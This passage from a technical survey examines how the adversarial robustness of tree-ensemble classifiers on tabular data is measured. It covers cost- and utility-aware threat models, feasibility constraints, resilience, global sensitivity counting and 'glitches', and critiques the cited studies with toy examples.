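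The method can also cover categorical features, such as a person's occupation, where a "small change" has no meaning. It finds the largest effect that changing each categorical feature could have, adds up the r₀ largest of these, where r₀ is the number of categorical features an attacker may change, and shifts the score distribution by that amount. When an attacker may change one categorical feature and move the numerical ones by up to 0.25 in L2 distance, the method certified 61.7% balanced accuracy on the Adult salary data and 47.7% on credit data. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% against any attack, which is better than the credit model's guarantee.

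A certificate for the smoothed classifier doesn't apply to the original trees. At (4.5, 4), with the same noise as before, p is 0.82 and the certified L1 radius is 1.6. The point (4, 3) is 1.5 away, and the original toy ensemble misclassifies it. The smoothed classifier predicts + there, so the certificate is correct for that classifier but would be false for the original ensemble. In some experiments with strong noise, training placed thresholds outside the range of the data. Such a split sends every real input down the same branch, so it contributes to the classification only when noise is added.

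The exact calculation doesn't extend to arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees. Horváth and colleagues consider this unimportant because Wang and colleagues found deeper trees much more sensitive to changes measured in these norms. But that finding relies on an incomplete verifier, which may have given looser bounds for deeper trees. Under L∞, where Andriushchenko and Hein could measure the robustness of both shallower and deeper trees exactly, robustly trained deeper trees usually did better than shallower ones.

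### When is the replacement worth it?

A certificate for a restricted model provides no information about the unrestricted model it replaces. When an attacker may change three pixels, the large-spread LightGBM model for digits has a robust accuracy of 0.96, while the ordinary model's is at most 0.65. A bank or an antivirus company that wants the guarantee has to deploy the restricted model and accept any loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

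Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. On the malware data, the large-spread forest loses 10 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and gains 10 points of robust accuracy. It makes fewer errors overall only if more than half of all inputs come from attackers who always find a successful change when one exists. On web spam, the forest loses 9 points and gains 1, so the threshold rises to 90%. For T-shirts and dresses, it is about 10%. This calculation counts all errors equally, although missing a malicious program may do far more harm than a false alarm.

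The restriction also limits the budgets at which the verifier is exact. A large-spread ensemble built for a budget of 0.015 allows exact checks at any smaller budget, but at larger ones the trees may interact. If an input is robust at 0.015, the method gives only a lower bound on its minimum adversarial distance. One-split ensembles don't have this limitation under L∞.

Training a smaller ordinary model may sometimes be enough to make robustness easy to measure. Calzavara and colleagues compared verification times on 500 inputs under L∞, using ordinary boosted ensembles trained with as many trees and nodes as their large-spread ones. At the largest budget, SILVA took 3,448 seconds on the ordinary clothing model and 2,142 on the ordinary web spam model, while verifying each large-spread model took 4 seconds. On the digits, however, SILVA took only 1 to 4 seconds and the large-spread verifier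 took 3 to 13. SILVA had failed to settle many inputs for the most accurate ordinary digits model, and that model's size seems to have caused most of the difficulty.

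## Which changes to a row of data should count?

The distances so far treat a one-unit change the same way for every feature and in both directions. This makes some sense for pixels, because they all measure brightness on the same scale and a person would still recognise a picture after a small change to all of them. The features in a row of a table have no common unit. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) describes a fraud detector that uses a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. It's unclear whether raising the amount from $200 to $201 is "imperceptible", and even less clear what that would mean for a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone.

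Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 only partly solves this. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can change an age by six years if the ages in the data run from 20 to 80, and any income by $200,000 if incomes run from zero to $2 million. A yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 can't switch from one to the other. Coding three job types as 1, 2 and 3 gives them an artificial order, so switching from the first to the third counts as twice as large a change as switching from the first to the second. And if one column is the sum of two others, the columns won't add up in almost every row the budget allows.

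### Scaling changes the distance but not the predictions

If someone converts a feature from metres to feet, and a tree's thresholds too, every prediction stays the same. The measured distance does not.

Suppose both features of the toy ensemble run from 0 to 10 in the data. After rescaling to between 0 and 1, the nearest misclassified point is 0.1 away from (5, 5) along x1 and 0.2 away along x2, so the L∞ distance is 0.2. If the dataset gains one row with x2 = 1,000, the gap along x2 shrinks to 0.002 and the L∞ distance falls to 0.1, although the ensemble hasn't changed. A second model that misclassifies (5, 5) only once x1 falls to 3.5 has a distance of 0.15 in both cases, so it ranks as less robust than the toy ensemble before the row is added and more robust afterwards.

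Percentile ranks, which Castiglione and colleagues used for their budgets, avoid this problem. Like a tree, they depend only on the order of the values, so a single extreme row hardly affects them. But the difference between two incomes' ranks measures how many people earn an amount in between, which has little to do with how hard it is to fake the higher income.

### Features that the attacker cannot change

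An attacker can't change some features, such as a blood group or a date of birth. If x1 is one of them, trees 1 and 2 always contribute a total of 4 at (5, 5), and tree 3 contributes at least −2. The score never falls below 2, so no change to x2 alone flips the prediction, and the distance rises from 2 to infinity. Fixing x2 instead has the same effect, because changing x1 alone can't lower the score below 1.5. One infinite distance makes the average over a test set infinite, so a study with fixed features has to report a median or the robust accuracy at a chosen budget.

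Restricting the attacker can never shorten the distance to the nearest row that fools the model. If a verifier proves that no change within an L∞ budget fools the model, the proof also covers every subset of those changes. But an attack that ignores the restrictions may return a row that no attacker could produce, so its success rate gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy under the real restrictions. This applies to Rajhans and Khawarey's comparison of five attacks.

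Altered rows can look harmless. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates "minor yet realistic" changes with a loan applicant from the German credit data. The attack lowers the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6 and raises the loan from 2,384 to 4,606 marks. But the new age is not a whole number, and the loan has nearly doubled.

### Rewriting rules with prices

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, in *Treant* (2020), replace the norm with a list of rules and a total budget K. *Treant* is mainly about a training algorithm, but its attacker model can be used to test any tree ensemble. A rule has the form

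[a, b] → [δₗ, δᵤ], for feature f at cost k.

Each rule lets the attacker add any amount between δₗ and δᵤ to a feature f if f lies between a and b, and each use of the rule uses k of the attacker's budget. The attacker can apply the rules in any order and as often as the budget allows.

For the toy ensemble, suppose one rule lets the attacker use 2 units of budget to lower x1 by up to 1, and another lets the attacker use 1 unit to lower x2 by up to 1 as long as x2 is between 4 and 10. From (5, 5), the attacker can lower x2 to 4 and then to 3, and lower x1 to 4, using 4 units in total. The ensemble is therefore robust at a budget of 3 but not at 4. If the second rule instead required x2 to be at least 4.5, the attacker could lower x2 only to 3.5, and no budget would be enough.

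The rules can reproduce an L0 budget exactly and approximate an L1 budget as closely as one likes. They can't reproduce an L∞ budget, because an attacker can always use the whole budget on one feature. Giving each feature its own budget would solve this.

The search for the worst attack is exact. It splits each reachable interval at the ensemble's thresholds and the rules' limits, then tries one representative change for each piece. This is slow when there are many rules, but Calzavara and colleagues found it fast enough for their experiments.

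On census data, where the task is to predict income, they gave the attacker six rules:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| "Never worked" becomes "works without pay" | 1 |
| "Divorced" or "separated" becomes "never married" | 1 |
| Any occupation becomes "other service" | 1 |
| Education falls by one level | 20 |
| Capital gain rises by up to $2,000 | 50 |
| Working week grows by up to 4 hours | 100 |

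The largest budget, 120, pays for $4,000 of extra capital gain and one step down in education.

Ordinary ensembles did badly under such rules. On a wine-quality dataset, half of the largest budget was enough to reduce the AUC of a boosted ensemble by at least 25.8% and that of a random forest by at least 15.5%. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

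Two earlier methods of robust training ranked differently on two datasets. At the largest budget on census data, adversarial boosting, the method of Kantchelian and colleagues, had an AUC of 0.79, while the robust trees of Chen, Zhang and colleagues had 0.53. At the largest budget on credit card data, adversarial boosting had 0.62 and the robust trees had 0.72. The data and the rules both differed, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal.

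### Costs that depend on the direction

It is easier to remove a digital signature from a malicious program than to add one from Microsoft. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, use this example to argue that costs should depend on the direction of a change as well as on the feature. During training, they allow each feature to move within the interval

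[xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ],

where lⱼ and hⱼ are larger for changes that are easier to make. Together these intervals still form a box with sides parallel to the axes, so verifiers built for L∞ can use it with little modification.

Limits on the direction of changes can also guide the choice of model. Attackers can easily add unused libraries to a malicious program, but removing useful ones is harder. If attackers can only increase features, a classifier whose malware score never falls when a feature rises is safe against changes of any size. According to Chen, Wang and colleagues, Incer and colleagues trained such classifiers.

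To measure robustness, Chen, Wang and colleagues add up the costs of all the changes:

cost = Σⱼ wⱼ · |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|,

where the weight wⱼ depends on the feature and on whether its value rises or falls. They then use the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues to minimise this cost instead of a norm. In the toy example, suppose each unit costs 1 when x1 rises, 4 when x1 falls and 2 when x2 falls. The expression to minimise is then 4p₁ + (1 − p₂) + 4p₃. The cheapest attack raises x1 just past 6 and lowers x2 to 3, at a cost of 5. Moving to (4, 3) costs 8, although the two attacks are equally far away in L1.

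"Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications" uses a detector of spam links on Twitter, with 25 features, as a case study. It sorts every increase and decrease in a feature by its cost to the attacker: negligible, low, medium or high. For example, adding hashtags has a low cost. Adding servers behind a malicious page has a high cost because the attacker must rent more "bulletproof" hosting, from companies that ignore complaints.

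They trained 19 boosted ensembles with different boxes and compared them with an ordinary model and three models trained for L∞ robustness with the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues. The table shows the average L1 distance and average cost of the minimum-cost attack for some of these models. The weights are listed in the order of the four classes, and an infinite weight rules out the change.

| Model | Accuracy | L1 distance | Cost with weights 1, 2, 4, ∞ | Cost with weights 1, 2, 3, 3 |
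|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| L∞, ε = 0.03 | 96.6% | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | 91.9% | 0.079 | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Cost-trained, M6 | 97.8% | 0.049 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Cost-trained, M10 | 98.5% | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.041 |
| Cost-trained, M12 | 96.9% | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.059 |

The choice of measure changes the ranking. M12 is more robust than M10 under L1 and the second set of weights, but less robust under the first set.

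Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that training with costs gives better accuracy and greater robustness to cost-aware attackers than training for L∞. M6 does beat the L∞ model at ε = 0.03 on both measures. But the L∞ models at ε = 0.05 and 0.1 have higher attack costs than all 19 cost-trained models, under all four sets of weights that the paper tests. These two L∞ models are less accurate, and the one at 0.1 wrongly flags 12% of harmless links, compared with 2.7% for M6. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that training with costs gives a better balance between accuracy and robustness.

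Every weight is at least 1, so an input's minimum weighted L1 distance cannot be less than its minimum unweighted L1 distance. Yet for another model, M19, the average unweighted distance is 0.047 and the average distance with weights 1, 2, 3 and 3 is 0.041. These cannot both be averages of exact minima over the same inputs, so small differences between models in these results mean little.

### When is an attack worth its cost?

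A limit on cost still treats all attacks as equally attractive. Kireev and colleagues point out that a fraudster gains more from a transaction of $2,000 than from one of $200, and can afford to spend more on disguising it. They write c(x, x′) for the cost of turning x into x′ and g(x′) for the gain if the attack succeeds. The attacker's profit, or utility, is

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

and the attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. If the changes don't affect the gain, this condition becomes

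c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ,

which gives each input its own budget. If the cheapest successful attack costs 5, an attacker who would gain 20 has a reason to carry it out, while one who would gain 3 does not.

They compared fixed budgets with this rule on detecting Twitter bots and fraudulent payments. The Twitter attacker buys accounts, likes and retweets on darknet markets. The fraudster can change the card type, email domain and device type. The table shows the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack succeeded, with τ = 0 in the column for profitable attacks.

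| Dataset | Smaller fixed budget | Larger fixed budget | Profitable attacks only | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 80% (budget 1,000) | 85% (budget 10,000) | 22% | 87% |
| Payments | 45% (budget 10) | 57% (budget 30) | 56% | 68% |

On the Twitter data, most successful attacks would cost more than they bring in. The same models could therefore look very fragile or fairly safe, depending on whether the measure includes the attacker's profit. Including profit makes much less difference on the payment data.

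The figures are averages over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, so they don't show how the trees did on their own. They also come from a greedy attack, which changes one feature at a time and picks the change that raises the model's score most per unit of cost. Its successful attacks cost 1.8 times the minimum on average. The median one cost the minimum, but a few cost more than 100 times as much. The true share of profitable attacks may therefore be higher than 22%.

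A model that resists one kind of attacker may not resist the other. On home loan data, Kireev and colleagues found that training a model to resist attackers with a fixed budget could increase the profit of attackers who weigh cost against gain. Their training method needs gradients, so this result isn't about trees.

### Rows that could not exist

Even a cheap change may produce an impossible row. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of constraint:

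- some features must stay fixed;
- every value must be of the right type and within its range, so an age is a whole number from 0 to 120, say;
- related features must agree, as in TotalDebt = MortgageDebt + CreditCardDebt.

TabularBench, an existing benchmark for models of tabular data, discards adversarial examples that break such constraints.

Constraints between features are the hardest to handle in a tree ensemble. Suppose x1 is an applicant's mortgage debt and x2 is their total debt, so x1 cannot exceed x2. Without this constraint, the nearest misclassified point to (5, 5) is (4, 3), but that point is invalid because its mortgage debt exceeds its total debt. The nearest valid misclassified point is (3, 3), which leaves the L∞ distance at 2 but raises the L1 distance from 3 to 4.

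The exact methods for trees find the nearest point in each box one feature at a time. A constraint such as x1 ≤ x2 cuts diagonally through the boxes, so the nearest point may violate it even when other points in the same box satisfy it. The mixed-integer program can still handle the constraint if it is linear, but its unknowns must then include the feature values as well as which side of each threshold they lie on.

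A valid row also has to correspond to something the attacker can do. Someone attacking a network intrusion detector controls the traffic, which software then turns into features, and the altered traffic must still do its harmful job. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) gives the example of making one packet larger to raise the feature for maximum packet length. This also increases the total amount of data sent. One action can therefore change several features, and an L0 budget counts each of them as a separate change.

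Threat models usually assume that a changed row keeps its true class. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement, arguing that an attack is a threat whenever the attacker achieves their goal with a feasible change they can afford. Dropping the requirement makes little difference for fraud, where a stolen card remains stolen whatever device the thief uses. But if a loan applicant pays off a debt and becomes a better borrower, a threat model without the requirement would count a correct approval as an error.

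### Does the altered row look genuine?

A row can satisfy every written constraint and still look odd. He and colleagues score altered rows on four properties:

- proximity is the L2 distance from the original row;
- sparsity is the share of features that changed;
- sensitivity is Σⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|/σⱼ over the numerical features, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j, so a change counts for more in a feature that varies little;
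- deviation measures how unusual the row is, given the way features vary together.

Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance,

MD(x′) = √((x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the data and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together. Suppose both toy features have a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (7, 7) and (7, 3) are equally far from (5, 5) in every norm, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5. The second is much stranger because x1 is high where x2 is low.

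*TabAttackBench* uses this measure inconsistently. It defines the distance from the mean, but its formula for the share of outliers measures the distance from the original row. The first version can count a row as an outlier because it was already unusual before the attack, while the second measures only the change. The benchmark tests five gradient-based attacks on logistic regression and three neural networks, but it doesn't test any trees. The four scores are calculated only from the rows, so they would work for attacks on any model.

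Comparing rows with a single mean for the whole dataset can miss a suspicious one. Suppose approved applicants typically owe about $5,000 and rejected ones about $30,000. A debt of $24,000 is ordinary among all applicants but unusual among the approved ones. In *Addressing key challenges of adversarial attacks and defenses in the tabular domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each altered row with the class that the model now assigns to it, a method they call class-specific anomaly detection. They explain in the paper's 2024 preprint that a small change may leave a row normal for its original class but abnormal for the class it imitates. The method will probably also flag some genuine rows that the model misclassifies, since these can also be unusual for their predicted class.

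Itzhakev and colleagues also propose a way to alter related features together so that the row remains coherent. They extend the detector with SHAP to check whether the features that drove a prediction are the ones that usually drive it for that class. But when a tree's SHAP contributions are constant inside a cell, an altered row has the same contributions as any genuine row in its new cell, so the check can flag it only if the whole cell is unusual for that class.

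Scores of this kind describe the quality of an attack, not the robustness of a model. They affect measured robustness only if they limit which altered rows count. One way to do this is to discard rows whose anomaly score exceeds a threshold. Kireev and colleagues suggest another way, which is to reduce the attacker's gain by the expected loss from being caught. This makes a strange row less profitable but doesn't rule it out.

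### Can scores with different costs be compared?

An obvious objection to all these costs is that somebody has to choose them. A budget of 60 in *Treant* and a budget of $30 for payment fraud are on different scales, so robustness figures from the two studies can't be compared. Calzavara and colleagues write that their rules resemble plausible attacks but serve mainly as a way to test models.

Kireev and colleagues reply that norms don't avoid the problem, because deciding how large an Lp change to allow also takes knowledge of the field. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ε = 0.1 is a neutral choice. It is less convincing as an argument against using norms to compare studies, because two laboratories can apply the same norm, scaling and budget to the same data even if they disagree about what an attacker can do.

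Their second reply is that the defender needs only a lower bound on the costs. If every change costs the real attacker at least as much as the estimate, then every attack within budget at the real costs is also within budget at the estimated costs, so a model that is robust under the estimate is also robust in reality. This guarantee doesn't extend to rankings, because the order of two models can change with the weights, as it does for M10 and M12. Publishing results for several sets of weights, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did, at least shows which comparisons depend on them. Other researchers can also rerun a published model with their own costs by changing only the weights in the expression that the mixed-integer program minimises.

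An infinite cost is a lower bound only if the change is impossible. Three of the four sets of weights in the Twitter study give infinite weight to the high-cost changes, including the one that requires more bulletproof hosting. Spammers with enough money can buy that hosting, so a robustness figure calculated as if they can't may be too optimistic.

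## What does a test-set score say about other inputs?

Robust accuracy describes how a classifier behaves on the rows of one test set, but a classifier in use mostly receives other rows. Even a proof of robustness at one test row doesn't show that the classifier would withstand an attack on a slightly different row.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of a small decision tree and two test sets of ten points each. The two sets lie close together, and the tree classifies nine of the ten points correctly in both. Its robust accuracy is 0.7 on the first set but 0.4 on the second, because three more points in the second set happen to lie close enough to a border between the classes for the attacker to move them across it.

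Their remedy is a stricter measure, resilience. A classifier is resilient at an input x if it is robust at x and stable at every input in a chosen neighbourhood N(x). The definition requires only stability at the neighbours because nobody knows their true classes. The resilience of a test set is the share of its inputs at which the classifier is resilient, so it cannot exceed robust accuracy. In the drawing, N(x) contains every input within an L∞ distance of 0.5 of x, and both test sets have a resilience of 0.4.

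In the toy ensemble, the nearest misclassified point to (5, 5) is 2 away in L∞, so the ensemble is robust there at a budget of 1.75. It is not resilient with a neighbourhood of 0.5, because the neighbourhood includes (5, 4.5). From that point, an attacker can lower x1 by 1 and x2 by 1.5 to reach (4, 3), where the score is −1.

When the attack and the neighbourhood both use L∞, resilience is robustness at a larger budget. A neighbour can lie up to η from x, and the attacker can move it by up to ε, so an attack can end at any point within ε + η of x. If all those points have the right class, the classifier is resilient at x. If one has a wrong class, either the attacker can reach it from a correctly classified neighbour, or the border between the classes runs through the neighbourhood and the inputs beside the border are unstable. At (5, 5), ε + η is 2.25, which exceeds the minimum adversarial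 distance of 2, so the classifier is not resilient there. Anyone who has the minimum adversarial distances for a test set can compute its resilience as the share of inputs whose distance is greater than ε + η.

### Mapping the unstable inputs

Calzavara and colleagues use a different method that needs no test set. They search the model for every region where it could be unstable, then check whether a neighbourhood touches one of these regions.

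For a single tree, the analysis starts at the root and works out which inputs can reach each node, with or without an attack. It records them as pairs of boxes, one for the original inputs and one for their altered versions, along with how much of the attacker's budget the change uses. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, a tree splits at x1 = 10 and an attacker can change one feature by up to 1. An input with x1 between 10 and 11 belongs on the right, but the attacker can move it to the left branch, where x1 ends up between 9 and 10. That change uses the whole budget, so the analysis rules out also moving the same input across a split on x2 further down. An input may be unstable if it reaches one leaf unaltered and the attacker can push it into a leaf with another class.

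For an ensemble, the analysis collects these pairs of boxes from all the trees and calculates which classes the whole ensemble could output in each box. It discards a pair if both boxes allow only the same single class, keeps it as unstable if the boxes have no class in common, and otherwise splits it into smaller pairs and checks those. The remaining pairs always cover every unstable input, even if the analysis stops early, so the resulting resilience figure is a lower bound.

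For the toy ensemble and an L∞ budget of 1, the attacker can cross a threshold from three bands of inputs:

- x1 above 3 and at most 5, around the threshold at 4;
- x1 above 5 and at most 7, around the threshold at 6;
- x2 above 2 and at most 4, around the threshold at 3.

Where x2 is above 4, the attacker cannot bring it down to 3, so the score stays at 1.5 or more whatever the value of x1. The analysis can therefore discard the parts of the two x1 bands above x2 = 4. Everything outside the remaining regions is stable. At a budget of 1.75, the unstable region extends up to x2 = 4.75 and includes (5, 4.5) but not (5, 5).

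The analysis runs once per model, and the result can be used with any test set and any neighbourhood. But it is slow for ensembles, which in practice often have hundreds of trees. On diabetes data with trees of depth 3, using 20 processor threads, it took seconds for 9 trees and about 16 minutes for 17.

### How far resilience falls below robustness

Calzavara and colleagues tested whether swings in robust accuracy like the one in their drawing occur in practice. They made 100 new versions of each test set by moving every row to a random point in its neighbourhood, and considered only versions on which accuracy stayed roughly the same. The attacker could change one feature by a fixed amount, from 0.03 to 0.20 of its range depending on the dataset. For ensembles of seven trees, the highest and lowest robust accuracy differed by at most about 0.07, far less than the 0.3 in the drawing.

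The largest swing, from 0.630 to 0.701, came from the diabetes data, where the test set has only about 154 rows. The standard error of robust accuracy on so few rows is about 0.04, so two random samples of that size could easily differ by as much. A larger test set would reduce that error, but resilience would not. On the Cod-RNA data, with about 11,900 test rows, an ordinary model's score ranged from 0.650 to 0.686, which is too wide a range for sampling error to explain. But the top of the range equals the score on the original test set, which suggests that the random moves systematically made the rows easier to attack. They may have moved rows into the gaps between training examples, where learning algorithms place thresholds.

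A second experiment found lower and upper bounds on resilience. The stability analysis gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, Calzavara and colleagues counted an input as a failure if the model was not robust at that input or at least one of its 100 random neighbours. In the table, "Treant" marks a tree trained with the robust method of that name.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Resilience, upper bound | Resilience, lower bound |
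|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless | 1 tree, depth 5 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.401 | 0.399 |
| Sensorless | 9 trees, depth 3 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Diabetes | 9 trees, depth 3 | 0.747 | 0.656 | 0.623 | 0.617 |
| Breast cancer | 1 tree, depth 5 | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Breast cancer | 1 Treant tree, depth 5 | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 | 0.793 |

The single Sensorless tree looks safe by robust accuracy, but more than half of the test inputs lie just beyond the attacker's reach, and a neighbourhood of only 0.03 would bring them within it. Of the breast cancer trees, the Treant tree has the higher robust accuracy but the lower resilience, so training for a fixed budget may have left many inputs barely outside that budget. Measuring robust accuracy at several budgets would probably have revealed both problems.

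Calzavara and colleagues treat the true resilience as unknown, but an exact verifier could have calculated it. Their attacker changes one feature by up to δ, and every feature can move by up to η within the neighbourhood. The points to check therefore form one box per feature, in which that feature can move by up to δ + η and the others by up to η. Each input in the diabetes data therefore needs eight checks.

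They acknowledge that resilience still depends on the test set, though less than robustness does. Resilience also requires choosing the size of the neighbourhood.

### Guarantees for every possible input

Requiring stability on every input can't replace the test set, because only a classifier that always gives the same answer can meet that requirement. Any other classifier has a border between its classes, with unstable inputs on both sides. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university with a cut-off grade. Two applicants with almost the same grade must get different answers if they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

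Global robustness avoids this by adding a third answer, "no reliable prediction". Any two inputs within a set distance of each other must then get the same class, unless at least one gets the third answer. Leino and colleagues proposed this for neural networks, which they trained to give the third answer. Calzavara and colleagues point out that their own stability analysis can convert any existing classifier. The converted classifier keeps its predictions where the analysis has proved stability and gives the third answer everywhere else. After conversion, an ordinary ensemble of nine trees would classify 63% of the diabetes test rows correctly, down from 74.7%.

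Other global properties concern only some of the features. In 2021, Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed several for security classifiers in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. One, as Calzavara and colleagues describe it, requires that any two inputs that differ only in chosen features receive close scores. Chen, Wang and colleagues could verify this property only for models they had trained to have it. These models were rule-based classifiers of a kind that includes tree ensembles.

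Calzavara and colleagues object that this is too strict, since it essentially forbids the model to use the chosen features, and that it ignores which inputs are likely. The first objection is overstated, because "close" allows those features a small effect. A spam filter may also need such a restriction for features that spammers can change freely.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

An ensemble violates this kind of property when it is sensitive to a set of features S, meaning that some pair of inputs agrees on every feature outside S but has scores that differ by more than some gap G. If S contains only race or sex, such a pair is evidence of unfair treatment, because it describes two people who differ in nothing else and still receive clearly different scores.

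A robustness verifier searches around a given row, whereas a sensitivity verifier has no starting row and must search the whole input space. Naik and colleagues report that Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues proved in 2025 that sensitivity verification is NP-hard, and solved it for reasonably large ensembles by rewriting it as conditions on yes-or-no variables.

One sensitive pair shows only that a problem exists somewhere, so Naik and colleagues count the cells from which changing the chosen features can shift the score by more than G. The toy ensemble has six cells, and the result depends heavily on what one counts.

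| Feature that may change | Cells where the class can change | Cells where the score can change by more than 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 6 |
| x2 | 4 | 0 |

Changing x1 changes the class only in the bottom row of the grid, where x2 is at most 3. Changing x2 changes the class in the left and right columns but not the middle one. The ensemble therefore depends more on x2 if we count class changes. But changing x1 can shift the score by 3 in every cell, while changing x2 shifts it by exactly 2.5, which is not above the gap, so the ensemble depends more on x1 if we count score shifts above the gap. Naik and colleagues count by score, so their figures don't show how often a decision would change.

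Their tool, XCount, also limits how many thresholds the change may cross. It works in three steps.

1. It lists the pairs of intervals on the chosen feature that are close enough together. With a limit of one threshold, x1 has two such pairs, left with middle and middle with right.
2. For each pair, it makes two copies of the ensemble, fixes the feature in one interval in each copy, and removes the branches that no input can then reach. It stores the difference between the two scores as a decision graph, which shows for which values of the other features the difference exceeds G.
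3. It combines the results. In the toy example each pair yields four cells, but both include the two middle cells, so the total is 6 instead of 8. To avoid double counting without storing every cell, XCount keeps a random sample of the cells it finds. If a later pair yields a sampled cell again, XCount removes that cell before it draws from the new pair. The final estimate is the size of the sample divided by the sampling rate.

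The estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses ε and δ. Both were 0.1 in the experiments. Where an exact count was available, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it.

Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 instances, each consisting of an XGBoost model and one feature. The models came from ten datasets and had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. With half an hour and 4 GB of memory per instance, XCount finished 1,552 (49%), while the best general-purpose counting program finished 721. XCount's success rate fell below half for models with more than 400 thresholds, and the largest model had 4,597.

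They suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. A bank using ε = 0.1 would then need an estimate of 0.9% or less to be confident of passing. However, XCount measures a share of cells, and cells vary greatly in size. The share can also change when the model's behaviour does not. Suppose someone adds a fourth tree to the toy ensemble that splits at x1 = 5 and outputs 0 on both sides. The ensemble's output is the same for every input, but the middle column becomes two columns and the grid now has eight cells. The class can change through x1 in four of them and through x2 in four, so x1 stays at 50% while x2 falls from 67% to 50%.

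Naik and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparison by using the thresholds of all the models together. They trained XGBoost on the Adult salary data with four strengths of L1 regularisation, a penalty on large leaf values that also discourages extra splits. As the penalty rose, ordinary accuracy barely changed, but the number of sensitive cells tended to fall. They conclude that the count can show whether regularisation has worked. But they kept the gap at 0.5, and a penalty that shrinks the leaf values also shrinks the differences between scores. Halving every leaf value in the toy ensemble would leave all its predictions unchanged, yet the count for x1 at a gap of 2.5 would fall from 6 to 0.

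### Glitches

Some changes of class are reasonable, such as the one at the university's cut-off grade. Chandra and colleagues therefore look for a more suspicious pattern. If the university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65, the model has a glitch. Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in a single feature, with x in the middle, where the score rises and then falls or falls and then rises. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance from x⁻ to x⁺:

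magnitude = min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|.

In the toy ensemble at x2 = 2, the score is −1 at x1 = 4, 2 at x1 = 5, and −1 again just above x1 = 6. Both jumps are 3 and the two outer points are just over 2 apart, so the glitch has a magnitude of just under 1.5. At x2 = 5, the score goes from 1.5 to 4.5 and back, which is a glitch of the same magnitude even though the class never changes. Vikriti, the search tool of Chandra and colleagues, looks only for glitches in which the class changes.

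If a function has a Lipschitz constant L, its glitches have magnitude at most L/2, because at least one of the two jumps between x⁻ and x⁺ happens over half the distance or less. For tree ensembles with discontinuous output, L is infinite, so this gives no limit.

Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. A single tree can have a glitch, although they state that a glitch always involves thresholds from two different trees. For example, a tree that splits on x1 at 4 and again at 6 can output 1, 4 and 1 as x1 increases. Large-spread ensembles, which keep the thresholds of different trees apart, can therefore still have glitches.

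Vikriti extends the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues. It uses three copies of the unknowns, one for each of the three inputs, and adds the conditions that define a glitch. Chandra and colleagues used it to find glitches in almost every published model they examined. In a breast cancer model, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased slightly. Three oncologists confirmed that this makes no medical sense. But the solver set the values of all the other features, and Chandra and colleagues do not show that a real patient could have those values.

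To compare glitches with ordinary robustness failures, they sorted the failures by the training data nearby. They call a failure anticipated if training examples within the same distance belong to different classes, and unanticipated if all those examples belong to one class. They checked 2,200 test inputs for a model trained on the ijcnn1 dataset and found 258 robustness failures, of which 35 were anticipated, 137 were unanticipated and 86 had too little training data nearby to tell. They also found 34 glitches around the same inputs.

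Chandra and colleagues conclude that counting robustness failures greatly overstates the number of real anomalies. This holds for some of their ten models. In one, 2,341 of 2,352 failures were anticipated. In another, none of the 461 failures were anticipated and 333 were clearly unanticipated, but the search for glitches found nothing, so relying on it alone would have missed all of these failures. Part of the reason is that a glitch involves one feature, while these robustness tests allow all features to change together.

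A glitch isn't always a mistake. Some risks, such as those that depend on body weight, really are lowest in the middle of a range, and a model that has learned this correctly will predict a risk that falls and then rises. Requiring the change to happen over a short distance makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Checking rules from the field

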